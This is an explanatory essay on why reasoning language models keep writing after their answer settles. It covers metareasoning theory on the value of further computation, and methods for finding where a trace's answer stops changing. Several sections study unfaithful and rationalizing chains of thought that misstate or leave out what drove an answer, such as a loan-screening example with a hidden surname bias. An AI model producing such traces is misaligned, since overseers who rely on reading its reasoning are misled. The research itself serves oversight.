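# When more reasoning stops changing a language model's answer, and whether what follows is rationalization

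## What happens when a model keeps reasoning after it has an answer

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They often keep writing long after the answer has stopped changing. Engineers mostly call this overthinking, because the extra text adds expense and delay. Researchers who want to oversee a model by reading its reasoning worry instead that text written after the model has an answer may only justify that answer, and may be little evidence of how the model reached it.

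*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a word problem in which 30% of a population own at least one television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the whole population that has at least four. A reasoning model might multiply 0.24 by 0.3 and write 7.2% within 200 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). It might then write "wait, let me check", redo the multiplication, try the case of 1,000 people (300 owners, 72 of them with at least four sets), and check whether the 24% refers to owners or to everybody. After a total of 1,000 tokens, it might give 7.2%, the same answer it had a fifth of the way through.

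That trace is invented, but real ones look much like it. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on scoring the structure of reasoning, includes one in which the open model GPT-oss-20B has to diagnose a patient with six weeks of symptoms. The model writes "So answer E. Let's double-check", states that the disorder in option E lasts one to six months, and gives E as its final answer. Six weeks falls within that range, so the text contains a real test that the answer passed. We can't tell from the text alone whether the model would have dropped E if the patient had been ill for eight months.

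### Tokens, traces and budgets

A model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text it writes before its final answer. A few years ago, models wrote short traces when asked; those that Lanham and colleagues collected averaged four sentences. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. The model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to write the kind of text that led to success. The resulting traces run to thousands of tokens. *Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 11,600 tokens per problem, with averages from 5,800 on programming tasks to 26,900 on competition mathematics.

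A model generates tokens one at a time, and each requires another pass of computation, so longer outputs take more time and electricity. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model took about 2 seconds per question on a standard set of mathematics problems and about 21 seconds on a harder competition set, where its outputs were between three and four times as long. Providers also commonly charge by the token.

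A reasoning budget caps how many tokens a model may spend on its trace. When the trace reaches the cap, the software closes it and makes the model answer from its reasoning so far. With a budget of about 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B reached the cap on 544 of Lorup's 8,983 test problems. On the hardest 1,276 problems, letting the cut-off traces continue to 80,000 tokens gave the model 32 more correct answers.

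Long reasoning sometimes helps, but much of it comes after the model's answer has stopped changing. Lorup interrupted reasoning traces every 2,048 tokens and made the model answer immediately. A trace's settling point is the earliest point from which every forced answer matches the final one. On the hard problems, 54% of the reasoning tokens came after the settling point, and on a broader mix of problems, 64% did. Half of all traces settled within the first 36% of their length. Min and colleagues studied five other models and found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer. The models in both studies have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, where the shares may well differ.

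At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million questions like those in Lorup's broader mix would cost about $115,000. Roughly $70,000 of that would pay for late reasoning, the text after the settling point. Users can't simply save this money, because the settling point is visible only once the trace is complete.

How often a model changes its answer while reasoning also depends on the task, which averages don't show. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model asked to pick a software tool kept the same choice from before its first sentence of reasoning through its last in 98% of cases. On mathematics questions with numeric answers, it kept the same answer throughout in only 19%.

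A model may keep reasoning after it has an answer partly because of how training assigns credit. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common training method gives one score to a whole attempt, so when an attempt succeeds, the steps that found the answer and the redundant paragraphs after it are reinforced equally. In the paper's training run, words related to checking became more frequent both before and after the right answer first appeared, and successful attempts repeated their answer more often than failed attempts at the same question. The difference in repetition could have another cause, because models tend to keep right answers and replace wrong ones when they recheck. They would then repeat right answers more often even if training had done nothing to favour repetition. *Reasoning Theater*,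 the research company Goodfire's summary of its own study, also remarks that if accuracy is all that counts, continuing may be perfectly rational even when the answer is nearly certain.

### Checking, repetition and rationalization

The text a model writes after reaching a provisional answer may be checking, repetition or rationalization. These are hard to tell apart by reading them because they differ in what would have happened if a problem had turned up.

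Checking is reasoning that comes after a provisional answer and could still overturn it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Goodfire's summary, gives a clear example. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a model's answer from its internal activations, and tracked its predictions as the large model DeepSeek-R1 worked on a question about the Python programming language. After the model had gone through the options, the probe gave about 90% to an answer that suits Python 2. At step 38, the model considered the fact that the question specified Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved to a different option. Stopping the model at step 37 would have produced the wrong answer with high apparent confidence.

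Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 label the rechecks in mathematical reasoning and found that about 85–95% only confirmed what the model already had. They conclude that models check too much. That may be right as a judgement about compute, but the high confirmation rate doesn't show that the confirming checks were useless, because even a flawless checker would confirm nine in ten intermediate results if nine in ten were correct.

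Further reasoning can also do damage. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, which leaves a correct answer unchanged, from harmful overthinking, in which the model reaches a correct answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. In the harmful case, the answer changes after it is first correct, so measuring only the reasoning after the answer settles will miss the damage.

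Repetition goes over earlier reasoning again with no chance of changing the answer. An early paper, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (2024), shows a response from QwQ-32B-Preview that contains 13 successive solutions to one problem. Boppana and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question on the phrase "New World Order". The probe assigned more than 90% probability to one option before the model had written a word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative, and Goodfire adds that the term does not mean the model is deceiving anyone.

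*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) comes close to saying that an unchanged answer proves the model did no checking. It examines 1,704 late steps in 314 traces, finds that the answer never changed in any of them, and argues that real verification would have produced at least a few revisions. A count that large is some evidence, but its strength depends on how many of the answers were wrong, because a good check of a right answer would also leave it unchanged.

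Rationalization is reasoning selected to support a conclusion already held, so that contrary findings would not have changed the conclusion. It can use the same words as real checking. In an experiment from *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), the model Qwen3-14B received an out-of-date reasoning trace together with current evidence that contradicted it. When the model simply continued from the trace, it gave the trace's answer in 72.2% of cases. When it was also told to check the trace against the evidence and follow the evidence where they disagreed, it gave the trace's answer in 73.6% of cases. When it started reasoning afresh, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it gave the answer supported by the evidence in 86.6% of cases. The experimenters planted the trace, so sticking to its answer is not by itself rationalization. But the result does show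 that an instruction to verify, or by extension the phrase "let me verify", is little guarantee that the answer will follow the evidence.

### Post-hoc, unfaithful and rationalized reasoning

Much of the literature conflates three terms that are better kept separate. For instance, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) counts reasoning as post-hoc when its steps are "retroactively constructed to rationalize a predetermined answer", a definition that combines a claim about timing with a claim about purpose.

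Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning written after the answer was in effect decided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term in roughly this sense, for cases where the answer is fixed before the trace begins. The term refers only to timing. Suppose a model would say that 91 is not prime if it had to answer immediately, and it then writes that 7 times 13 is 91. This proof is post-hoc but valid, and it would be valid even if the model had started from a guess.

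Reasoning is unfaithful if it misrepresents what produced the answer, and it can be unfaithful without being post-hoc. For example, a model that screens loan applications might list an applicant's debts, compare the total with income and recommend refusal. Without that working it would have recommended approval, so the reasoning did determine the answer. But if the applicant's surname influenced which debts the model listed and the trace never mentions the surname, the trace leaves out a cause of the answer, even if every line in it is true.

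In a variant of the loan example, the model rationalizes. It has settled on refusal and cites a late payment. If we remove the late payment from the file, it cites a short employment history, and if we remove that too, it finds another reason to refuse. Rationalization is always post-hoc, since it needs a conclusion to defend, but post-hoc reasoning need not be rationalization. The proof about 91 was post-hoc, yet it would have failed if the multiplication had come out differently. Rationalization can also be faithful. A trace that opens with "I have settled on C, and here is the best case for it" is openly one-sided.

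There is some evidence that unfaithful reasoning and post-hoc reasoning can occur separately in practice as well as in invented cases. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's initial leaning was weak. Answers that stayed the same with and without a chain of thought, the usual sign of post-hoc reasoning, occurred mostly where the leaning was strong. Using one as a measure of the other would therefore often pick out the wrong questions.

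Rationalization is the hardest of the three to detect because a single trace seldom reveals it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in pairs of logically opposite questions, and flags a pair when no single stable rule could have produced both answers, even if each trace looks sensible by itself. The model may instead have recalled different facts on the two occasions, an explanation the paper takes seriously but argues against.

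### Where the question comes from

Research on when a machine should stop thinking and act is older than language models. Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) considered medical programs whose full analysis could take longer than a patient could wait. It proposed weighing the benefit of more computation against the harm of delay, an idea now known as the value of computation. Dean and Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) described a robot that must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The longer the robot analyses an image, the likelier it is to be right, but a right answer that comes too late is no better than no answer. Dean and Boddy argued for procedures that can be interrupted at any moment and return their best answer so far, which they named anytime algorithms. A reasoning model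 under a token budget is in much the same position as the robot, but Dean and Boddy assumed that results improve steadily with time, whereas a reasoning model sometimes abandons a correct answer after more reasoning.

The other line of work began with doubts about explanations. By 2023 it was common to claim that step-by-step reasoning made language models easier to understand, and Lanham and colleagues asked whether the written steps affected the answer. They cut reasoning off partway and made the model answer, which changed the answer less than 10% of the time on some tasks and more than 60% on another. They cautioned that this doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful, because post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful and reasoning that isn't post-hoc may still be unfaithful. Datta and colleagues have since adapted the same interruption to save tokens, which connects the two lines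 of work.

Someone who has to set a reasoning budget, or decide how far to trust a trace, therefore faces several practical questions. How much must another thousand tokens raise the chance of a right answer to be worth generating? Where in the trace did the answer stop changing, and did interrupting the model to find out alter the answer it gave? If the text after that point had identified a mistake, would the answer have changed? When should a single run stop, and how should one divide a fixed number of tokens between easy and hard questions? How should an overseer interpret a long check that looks careful but ends with the same answer it started with?

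## Calculate whether more reasoning is worth its cost

Another thousand tokens of reasoning are worth generating if the expected improvement is worth more than the tokens cost. The two can be compared using the token price, which is the cost of one token measured in correct answers. Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens and a correct answer is worth $1 more to the user than a wrong one. A thousand tokens then cost one cent, or 0.01 of a correct answer, so they have to raise the chance of a correct answer by at least one percentage point. If a correct answer is worth $100 more, a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. For users who mind waiting, the cost also includes the delay.

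The harder part is estimating the improvement, because the decision to continue comes before anyone has seen what the extra reasoning turns up.

### The value of a computation

*Principles of metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) is the standard treatment of metareasoning, which is reasoning about whether to keep reasoning and what to reason about. It weighs how much a computation will improve the eventual decision against the resources the computation uses.

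For a question with several candidate answers, the calculation goes as follows. A reasoner that stops now gives the answer it thinks most probable, and its chance of being right is that answer's probability. If it first carries out a computation, the result will shift the probabilities, and it will then give whichever answer has come out on top. It doesn't know the result in advance, so it averages over the possible results, weighting each by how likely it is. The value of the computation is that average, minus the chance of being right now, minus the cost:

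VOC(c) = E[maxₐ P(a | r)] − maxₐ P(a) − cost(c)

Here c is the computation, r is its result, a ranges over the candidate answers, and E is the average over results. The maximum is inside the average because the reasoner chooses an answer after seeing the result.

A computation that cannot change the choice therefore has negative value, even if it may greatly change the reasoner's confidence. Suppose answer A will still be the most probable one whatever the result. The first term is then the average of A's probability after the computation. For a reasoner with consistent beliefs, that average equals A's probability now, since a reasoner that expected to be more confident of A later would already have reason to be more confident. So the first two terms cancel, and only the cost is left.

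All of the benefit therefore comes from results that would change the answer. Each of these results contributes its chance of occurring multiplied by the difference between the new answer's probability and the old answer's, given that result. The expected benefit is the sum of these contributions.

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, apply the same reasoning to a medical case. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must recommend for or against a mechanical ventilator. Using a ventilator unnecessarily may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, but withholding one she needs may mean cardiac arrest. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of respiratory failure is above the threshold at which the two options are equally good. If that threshold were 0.3, and more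 inference were sure to leave the program's estimate between 0.5 and 0.7, the program should recommend the ventilator immediately. Treatment also loses value the longer a patient in respiratory failure goes without it.

### Two checks on one answer

Suppose a model has two candidate answers, A and B, and gives A a probability of 0.9. It can run a check on A that is right with probability 0.8, whether A is correct or wrong. Repeated checks err independently.

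Of 1,000 such questions, A is correct on 900, and the check wrongly goes against it on 180 of those. A is wrong on the other 100, and the check correctly goes against it on 80 of those. So the check goes against A on 260 questions, and A is correct on 180 of them. An unfavourable check therefore lowers the probability that A is correct from 0.9 to 0.69 (180/260), but A is still the better answer. A favourable check raises the probability to 0.97. The model gives A either way, so a single check isn't worth any extra computation.

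If a second check also goes against A, the model should now switch to B. Both checks go against A on 36 of the questions where A is correct and 64 of those where it is wrong, so the probability that A is correct is 0.36.

So consider a plan in which the model always makes the first check, and makes the second only if the first is adverse.

| Results | Questions per 1,000 | Probability of A afterwards | Answer given | Right answers |
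|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 740 | 0.97 | A | 720 |
| Adverse, then favourable | 160 | 0.90 | A | 144 |
| Adverse, then adverse | 100 | 0.36 | B | 64 |

Under the plan, the model gets 928 questions right, compared with 900 without checking. The plan uses 1,260 checks, or 1.26 per question, so each check adds an average of 0.022 right answers. The plan is therefore worth following if a check costs less than 0.022 times the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token check costs half a cent, so that difference must be at least 23 cents.

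Checking changes the answer on only 100 of 1,000 questions, and on 36 of those 100 it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The checking was still worth doing, even though someone who read the traces would see mostly unchanged answers and many harmful changes.

### Looking only one step ahead

The first check in this plan has no value by itself, but the whole plan does, so the check's value depends on how we define the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) gives Russell and Wefald's full definition as the improvement from carrying out a computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of everything that follows. The one-step, or myopic, version assumes that the reasoner will stop right after the next computation. If each check costs 0.01, the first check has a one-step value of −0.01. Under the full definition,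 it is worth 0.0154 as the start of the two-check plan, which is the gain of 0.028 minus 0.0126 for the checks.

The one-step value is much easier to calculate, so practical systems tend to use it. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves several results about what a reasoner loses by using this shortcut. In the paper's setting, a reasoner must choose one of several options and can first run computations to gather evidence about them, each of which reduces its final payoff by a fixed amount.

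One of their theorems is that whenever the one-step rule would continue computing, the optimal policy would too. If one more computation followed by stopping is better than stopping now, the optimal policy can do at least that well by continuing. The one-step rule can therefore err only by stopping too early, as it does in the example, where it answers A without checking.

Another theorem shows that if the one-step rule calls for stopping in the reasoner's present state, and would also do so in every state that further computation could lead to, then stopping is optimal. The two-check example fails this condition because an adverse first check leads to a state in which the rule calls for continuing. That check leaves A at 0.69, and a second check raises accuracy on those questions to 0.80, so the second check is worth running whenever the accuracy gain required to justify it is below 0.108.

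The condition does hold when each new piece of evidence changes the estimate less than the one before. Hay and colleagues give the example of choosing between an option with a known success rate and an unfamiliar one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The reasoner can simulate the unfamiliar option as often as it likes. If the known rate is one half, then after n simulations the next one can raise the expected payoff by at most 0.25/(n + 3), counting a success as 1. If each simulation subtracts 0.01 from the payoff, the one-step rule has certainly stopped by the 22nd. Since it would also stop at every later point, the optimal policy has stopped by then too.

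How much the one-step rule loses in practice depends on the penalty for each round of deliberation. Callaway and colleagues tested it on a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a stock will rise, where each round supplies one noisy vote and the reasoner can take up to 29. They compared it with a learned rule that also considers how much perfect information would be worth. Across the penalties at which the best policy deliberates more than once, the learned rule scored 20.3% higher on average, and it was never more than about 5% below the optimum. When the penalty was high, the one-step value was an accurate guide because there was seldom a reason to plan for a second step.

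The shortcut can still work. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, call the one-step assumption "untenable in general", but their program that relied on it soundly beat a standard search program at the board game Othello while examining far fewer positions. The assumption causes problems when several pieces of evidence are needed to overturn an answer, which is usually the case once a model is fairly confident.

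### How much checking can be worth buying

Before it starts, a reasoner can set an upper limit on how much effort to put in. The limit is the value of perfect information, which is the improvement it would get from being told the truth without having to reason. In the example this is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, because perfect information would make every answer right.

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for each computation. The value of perfect information is how much it would raise the reasoner's expected accuracy. An optimal reasoner can always answer immediately, so its expected accuracy minus its expected total penalty can't be lower than its current accuracy. Its expected accuracy also can't be higher than it would be with perfect information, so its expected total penalty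 can't exceed the value of that information. If perfect information would raise accuracy by 0.1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.01, the reasoner should make no more than 10 checks on average.

The best amount of reasoning is usually well below the ceiling. If the model in the example can make unlimited independent checks, with 0.01 deducted for each, it should stop when favourable checks outnumber adverse ones by two, or adverse ones outnumber favourable ones by five. This takes 3.75 checks on average and raises accuracy to 0.993. After the deductions, the result is 0.955, compared with 0.915 for the two-check plan and 0.900 for answering immediately.

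The ceiling is most useful when confidence is high. If A starts at 0.99 rather than 0.9, perfect information is worth only 0.01. A single check would cancel that gain, so the model should answer without checking. The difference between 90% and 99% confidence therefore decides whether the model should check at all.

Perfect information is also a generous standard for a model that can only think. Horvitz and colleagues use a stricter one, the value of perfect computation, which is what the reasoner would gain by finishing its analysis instantly. That analysis would give the best conclusion from the available evidence, which could still be wrong. Suppose A is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and the model lacks a necessary fact in six of them and makes a reasoning error in the other four. More thinking can correct only those four, so it is worth at most 0.04, and the ceiling drops from 10 checks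 to 4.

These limits apply to the average, and a single run can go far beyond them. A favourable check and an adverse one cancel exactly, leaving the model's probabilities where they were two checks earlier. If continuing was optimal then, it is optimal now, regardless of the money already spent. Any two successive checks cancel with probability 0.32, so about one run in 300 will begin with five cancelling pairs and reach its eleventh check with A still at 0.9.

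Hay and colleagues construct an example of the same type, in which there is no upper limit on the number of computations the optimal policy might perform. Their own theorem implies that this policy still stops with probability one, because a policy with any positive probability of never stopping would have an infinite expected cost. This contradicts their introduction, which describes an optimal policy that might "compute forever". A very long trace can therefore result from sensible control and an unlucky run of conflicting evidence, but bad luck is not a plausible explanation if most traces are very long.

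### Performance profiles

Calculating the value of each computation in advance requires a model of its possible results, which is often unavailable. It is easier to run a procedure on many problems and record how good its answers are after different amounts of time. The resulting curve of expected quality against computation is called a performance profile.

Dean and Boddy sort these profiles by shape. Under one-shot improvement, the procedure produces no result until a certain moment, then produces the full result. Under linear improvement, each unit of time improves the result by the same amount, either without limit or up to a maximum. Under diminishing returns, the curve keeps rising but never gets steeper.

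When each additional token improves accuracy less than the one before, a model should stop reasoning once the next tokens would cost more than the added accuracy is worth. Suppose a model is right half the time if it answers immediately, can never exceed 90% accuracy, and closes half of the remaining gap to 90% with each additional thousand tokens. Its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.875 and 0.8875. If a thousand tokens cost 0.02 times the value of a right answer, the fourth thousand is worth buying because it adds 0.025 to accuracy, but the fifth is not because it adds only 0.0125. If the token price halves, the fifth thousand becomes worth buying, but the sixth does not.

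The rule fails for other shapes. On a one-shot profile the slope is zero at the start, so the rule would stop there, even if 2,000 tokens would certainly produce the answer. The calculation should compare the full jump with the full cost of reaching it. The two-check plan has a similar shape, because accuracy stays at 0.900 after the first check and rises to 0.928 after the second. In their survey of the field, *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2002) infer diminishing returns from the assumption that answers never get worse. The two-check profile is a counterexample, because it never falls and it gets steeper.

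Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision less than the previous one did. Stopping by slope and stopping by one-step value can therefore both end reasoning too early when a later computation would help more than the next one, so it is worth checking the shape of a profile before relying on either.

### Procedures that can stop at any time

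Dean and Boddy define an anytime algorithm as one that returns an answer whenever it stops, can pause and resume with negligible overhead, and produces answers that improve with time in a well-behaved way. Horvitz had proposed similar requirements a year earlier. The value of the result should rise continuously with computation, never fall, and eventually reach the value of the complete solution.

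Later work distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which can stop without warning and still return their best result so far, from contract algorithms, which must have their time limit set in advance and may have nothing useful to return if they stop early. Software that cuts off a reasoning model at an arbitrary point uses it as an interruptible algorithm. Telling the model at the start that it has 2,000 tokens treats it as a contract algorithm and allows it to choose a shorter method.

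A contract algorithm can be made interruptible by running it with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, and keeping the result of the last completed run. The worst time to interrupt is just before a run finishes. If the eight-second run is about to end, about 15 seconds have passed and the best available result comes from the four-second run. In general, the last completed run had at least a quarter of the elapsed time, so getting the same result can take up to four times as long as a single run with the time limit set in advance.

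Classical anytime algorithms are often well behaved because they can check whether a new result is better than the old one. Schut and Wooldridge give the example of planning a round trip through many cities. The program starts with any route and repeatedly tries random changes, keeping a change only if it makes the route shorter, so its best result never gets worse. A model answering a question usually has no such measure, so when it replaces one answer with another, it relies on the same judgement that produced the first.

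### Watching the progress of a single run

A performance profile averages over many problems, and individual runs may look nothing like it. The smooth curve that rises from 0.50 towards 0.90 could come from 100 questions where each answer arrives all at once. The model might get 50 right immediately, 20 more during the first thousand tokens, then 10, then 5, then 2 or 3. A fixed budget of 4,000 tokens per question uses 400,000 tokens. A controller that detected each right answer as it arrived, and stopped there, would get the same accuracy with about 115,000.

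No real controller has perfect information about this, but partial information also helps. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control such procedures when their progress is uncertain. A controller can fix the running time in advance, which suits procedures whose progress varies little from one problem to the next, or it can monitor the run and revise the stopping time according to its progress.

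Hansen and Zilberstein's *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* describes a monitoring technique that accounts for how much the procedure's performance varies, how a solution's value changes with time, and how well the monitor can judge the current solution. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues credit later work by Hansen and Zilberstein (2001) with a method that looks more than one step ahead. The method uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the last possible decision.

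In the two-check example, the model can make at most two checks, with a penalty of 0.01 for each. After an adverse first check, stopping gives it a 0.69 chance of being right, while checking again gives a net 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79, so it should check again. After a favourable first check, it should stop, with a 0.97 chance of being right. These values determine the first decision. Stopping at the start gives 0.90. Checking gives 0.79 in 26% of cases and 0.97 in the other 74%, minus 0.01 for the first check, which comes to 0.915. The model should therefore make the first check, even though it would stop under a one-step rule.

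The same procedure can also decide whether to check how well a run is going. Checking interrupts the run and may use resources, so at each point the controller has a third option, which is to continue for a while without checking.

### What the theory predicts about an answer that has stopped changing

A reasoner that controls its thinking perfectly will usually keep reasoning after its answer has stopped changing. In the two-check plan, the forced answer is A from beginning to end on 900 of 1,000 questions. By definition, those traces settle before the first check, so all their reasoning is late reasoning. They contain 1,060 of the plan's 1,260 checks, so 84% of the checking is late reasoning, even though the plan is worth following whenever a check costs less than 0.022.

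Lorup's figure of 64% late reasoning shows how much an observer with perfect hindsight could have saved. The model didn't have that hindsight, so the figure doesn't show how much of the text was a mistake to generate.

The theory makes testable predictions. Late reasoning should get slightly longer as tokens get cheaper. In the example with unlimited checks, cutting the price tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, means the model should continue until favourable checks outnumber adverse ones by three instead of two, which raises the average number of checks from 3.75 to about 5.5. Late reasoning should also be longer where a mistake would do more harm, and should disappear where confidence is so high that perfect information is worth less than the next check costs. A model that writes the same lengthy recheck at 90% and 99% confidence is not weighing the benefits of checking against its costs.

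The theory also implies that if a consistent reasoner gives A a probability of 0.9, its later probabilities for A should average 0.9 over many such questions. Favourable checks will be common and raise its confidence a little, while rarer adverse checks will lower it a lot. If confidence in the provisional answer rises on average during the trace, the model was either underconfident at the start or is now treating its own repetition as evidence. The average must include traces in which the answer later changed. In the two-check plan, keeping only the traces that ended with A raises the average from 0.90 to 0.96 even though nothing is wrong.

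### Where language models break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that a reasoner can't expect to lose by thinking, apart from the time and compute it uses, because it can always disregard a result that doesn't help. Language models can lose, but showing that a model sometimes reasons from a right answer to a wrong one, the harmful overthinking described earlier, isn't enough to establish that it loses overall. We also need to count the wrong answers it corrects. The two-check plan abandons 36 right answers per 1,000 but still gains overall because it corrects 64 wrong ones. A model that loses more right answers than it gains would contradict the theory.

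This can happen when the model's probabilities are wrong. Suppose it gives A a probability of 0.9 on questions where A is correct 97% of the time. Following the two-check plan would lower its accuracy from 0.970 to 0.950, because A is usually still correct when both checks go against it. If A is correct only 70% of the time, the plan would raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.86, nearly six times the gain the model would calculate. If each check counted as a loss of 0.05 in accuracy, the model would wrongly decline to check. A stopping rule based on the model's confidence is therefore only as good as the match between that confidence and the model's actual accuracy, which anyone setting the rule should measure on the kind of question the model will face.

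Correlation between checks reduces the gain even more. In the example, the second check's errors were independent of the first's. Suppose instead that the second check merely repeats the first verdict in some share of cases. Each ten percentage points of repetition reduce the gain of 0.028 by 0.0128, so the gain reaches zero at 22%. Beyond that point, two adverse checks no longer justify switching, and the two-check plan is worthless even if the checks are free.

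A model that rechecks its own work can easily repeat a mistake, because the second check comes from the same network and follows on from the text of the first. In the question about television sets, redoing the multiplication of 0.24 by 0.3 may catch an arithmetic error, but no amount of repetition will reveal that the model has misread which group the 24% refers to. Rereading the question can reveal that mistake. The number of checks in a trace is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence they supply, and a different kind of check is usually worth more than another of the same kind.

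Finally, the theory ignores the computation needed to decide whether to continue. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove that choosing which deliberation to carry out is computationally hard in three basic settings. Lin and colleagues show that, for planning problems, finding the best point to stop can take appreciably longer than solving the original problem, and may require solving it along the way. A controller would then have to decide how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. Lin and colleagues settle for the one-step rule, reapplying it at every step so that the planner can reconsider, and report that this works well in their experiments.

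Deciding whether a language model should keep reasoning itself takes computation, including any tokens used for forced answers or for reasoning about whether to reason. With a penalty of 0.01 per check, the two-check plan gains 0.0154 per question after penalties, so a controller whose own computation carries a penalty larger than this gain leaves the user worse off than answering immediately. The usual remedy is to do most of the calculation before the question arrives, by working out a table of decisions or training a stopping rule.

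## Find the point where the answer stops changing

Researchers find where a model's answer stops changing by cutting its finished reasoning trace at many points and making the model answer from each prefix. Reading the trace doesn't reliably reveal this point, because models write phrases like "let me check" whether or not the answer is about to change.

### The original experiment

The method goes back to Lanham and colleagues, who gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question. They cut each sample after every sentence, from no reasoning up to the full text, and asked the model for its most likely answer at each cut. If a prefix already produced the final answer, the model hadn't needed the remaining sentences to reach it.

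Each task's score is the area above a curve that plots how often the forced answer matches the final one against the fraction of the reasoning kept. A score of 0 means that the model gives its final answer however much of the reasoning is kept, even none, and higher scores mean that the later sentences matter more. Algebra word problems scored 0.44, logic questions from a civil service exam scored 0.26, and the other six tasks scored 0.12 or less. On the algebra problems, forced answers seldom matched the final one until the last two sentences.

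How many answers the reasoning changed was only weakly related to how much it raised accuracy. On the logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, although this task had the second-highest score for changed answers. Reasoning can change many answers without improving accuracy if it makes right answers wrong about as often as it corrects wrong ones. So an answer that settles late doesn't prove that the reasoning helped.

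### The procedure

Later studies apply the same test to much longer traces, in six steps.

1. Split the finished trace into steps. Datta and colleagues use sentences, Boppana and colleagues use paragraphs, and Lorup uses blocks of 2,048 tokens.
2. Cut the trace after each step, and once before the first step. The empty prefix shows what the model would answer with no reasoning.
3. Force an answer from each prefix. Software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, adds the opening words of an answer, such as "The final answer is", and lets the model complete it.
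4. Record the answers in order, counting equivalent answers such as 1.5 and 3/2 as the same.
5. Smooth out brief flips, where the answer changes for a step or two and then changes back.
6. Locate the last change.

The opening words in step 3 matter because a model may go on reasoning inside its answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) prevents this by opening the box for the final answer in advance, so that the model only has to fill it in. *VERS* (2026) found that, from the same prefixes, answers given this way were right 39.5% of the time, compared with 49.4% when the model closed its reasoning and wrote an answer freely. The boxed answer is the better measure of what the model can answer without further reasoning, but it understates the accuracy a user would get if the reasoning stopped there.

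Step 4 takes more judgement when there is no fixed set of answers. In one of Datta and colleagues' tasks, the model writes a search query. They convert each query into a vector and count two queries as the same if their cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction, is at least 0.9. With a stricter threshold, they would count more changes in the same traces.

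Closer cuts locate the settling point more precisely but take more computation. Each of Lorup's forced answers reuses the computation already done for the prefix and adds about 48 tokens, so cutting every 2,048 tokens adds only about 2% more tokens. Cutting after every 20-token sentence would add more tokens than the trace itself contains. But with cuts 2,048 tokens apart, an answer that changes for good at token 4,200 isn't checked until token 6,144, which puts the measured settling point almost 2,000 tokens late. Wide spacing can also miss flips between cuts, making the answer seem to settle earlier than it did.

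### Locating the last change

Let A₀ be the answer with no reasoning, Aᵢ the forced answer after step i, and Aₙ the answer after the whole trace. Datta and colleagues define the last switch as

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

The step t* is the last one after which the answer changes, so the settling point is step t* + 1. If the answer never changes, t* is set to −1 and the settling point is step 0, before any reasoning.

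Because the formula looks for the last change, one stray flip near the end can move the settling point a long way. Datta and colleagues therefore smooth the sequence by keeping the old answer until a new one has appeared k times in a row. Here is an invented trace of ten steps, smoothed with k = 3:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
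| Forced answer | B | B | C | B | D | D | D | C | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | B | B | B | B | B | B | D | D | D | D | D |

The unsmoothed sequence changes five times and settles at step 8, so 20% of the steps are late reasoning. The smoothed sequence changes once and settles at step 6, so 40% of the steps are late reasoning. The model first gave D at step 4, but under the smoothing rule an answer counts only from its third appearance in a row. Counting from step 4 would raise the figure to 60%.

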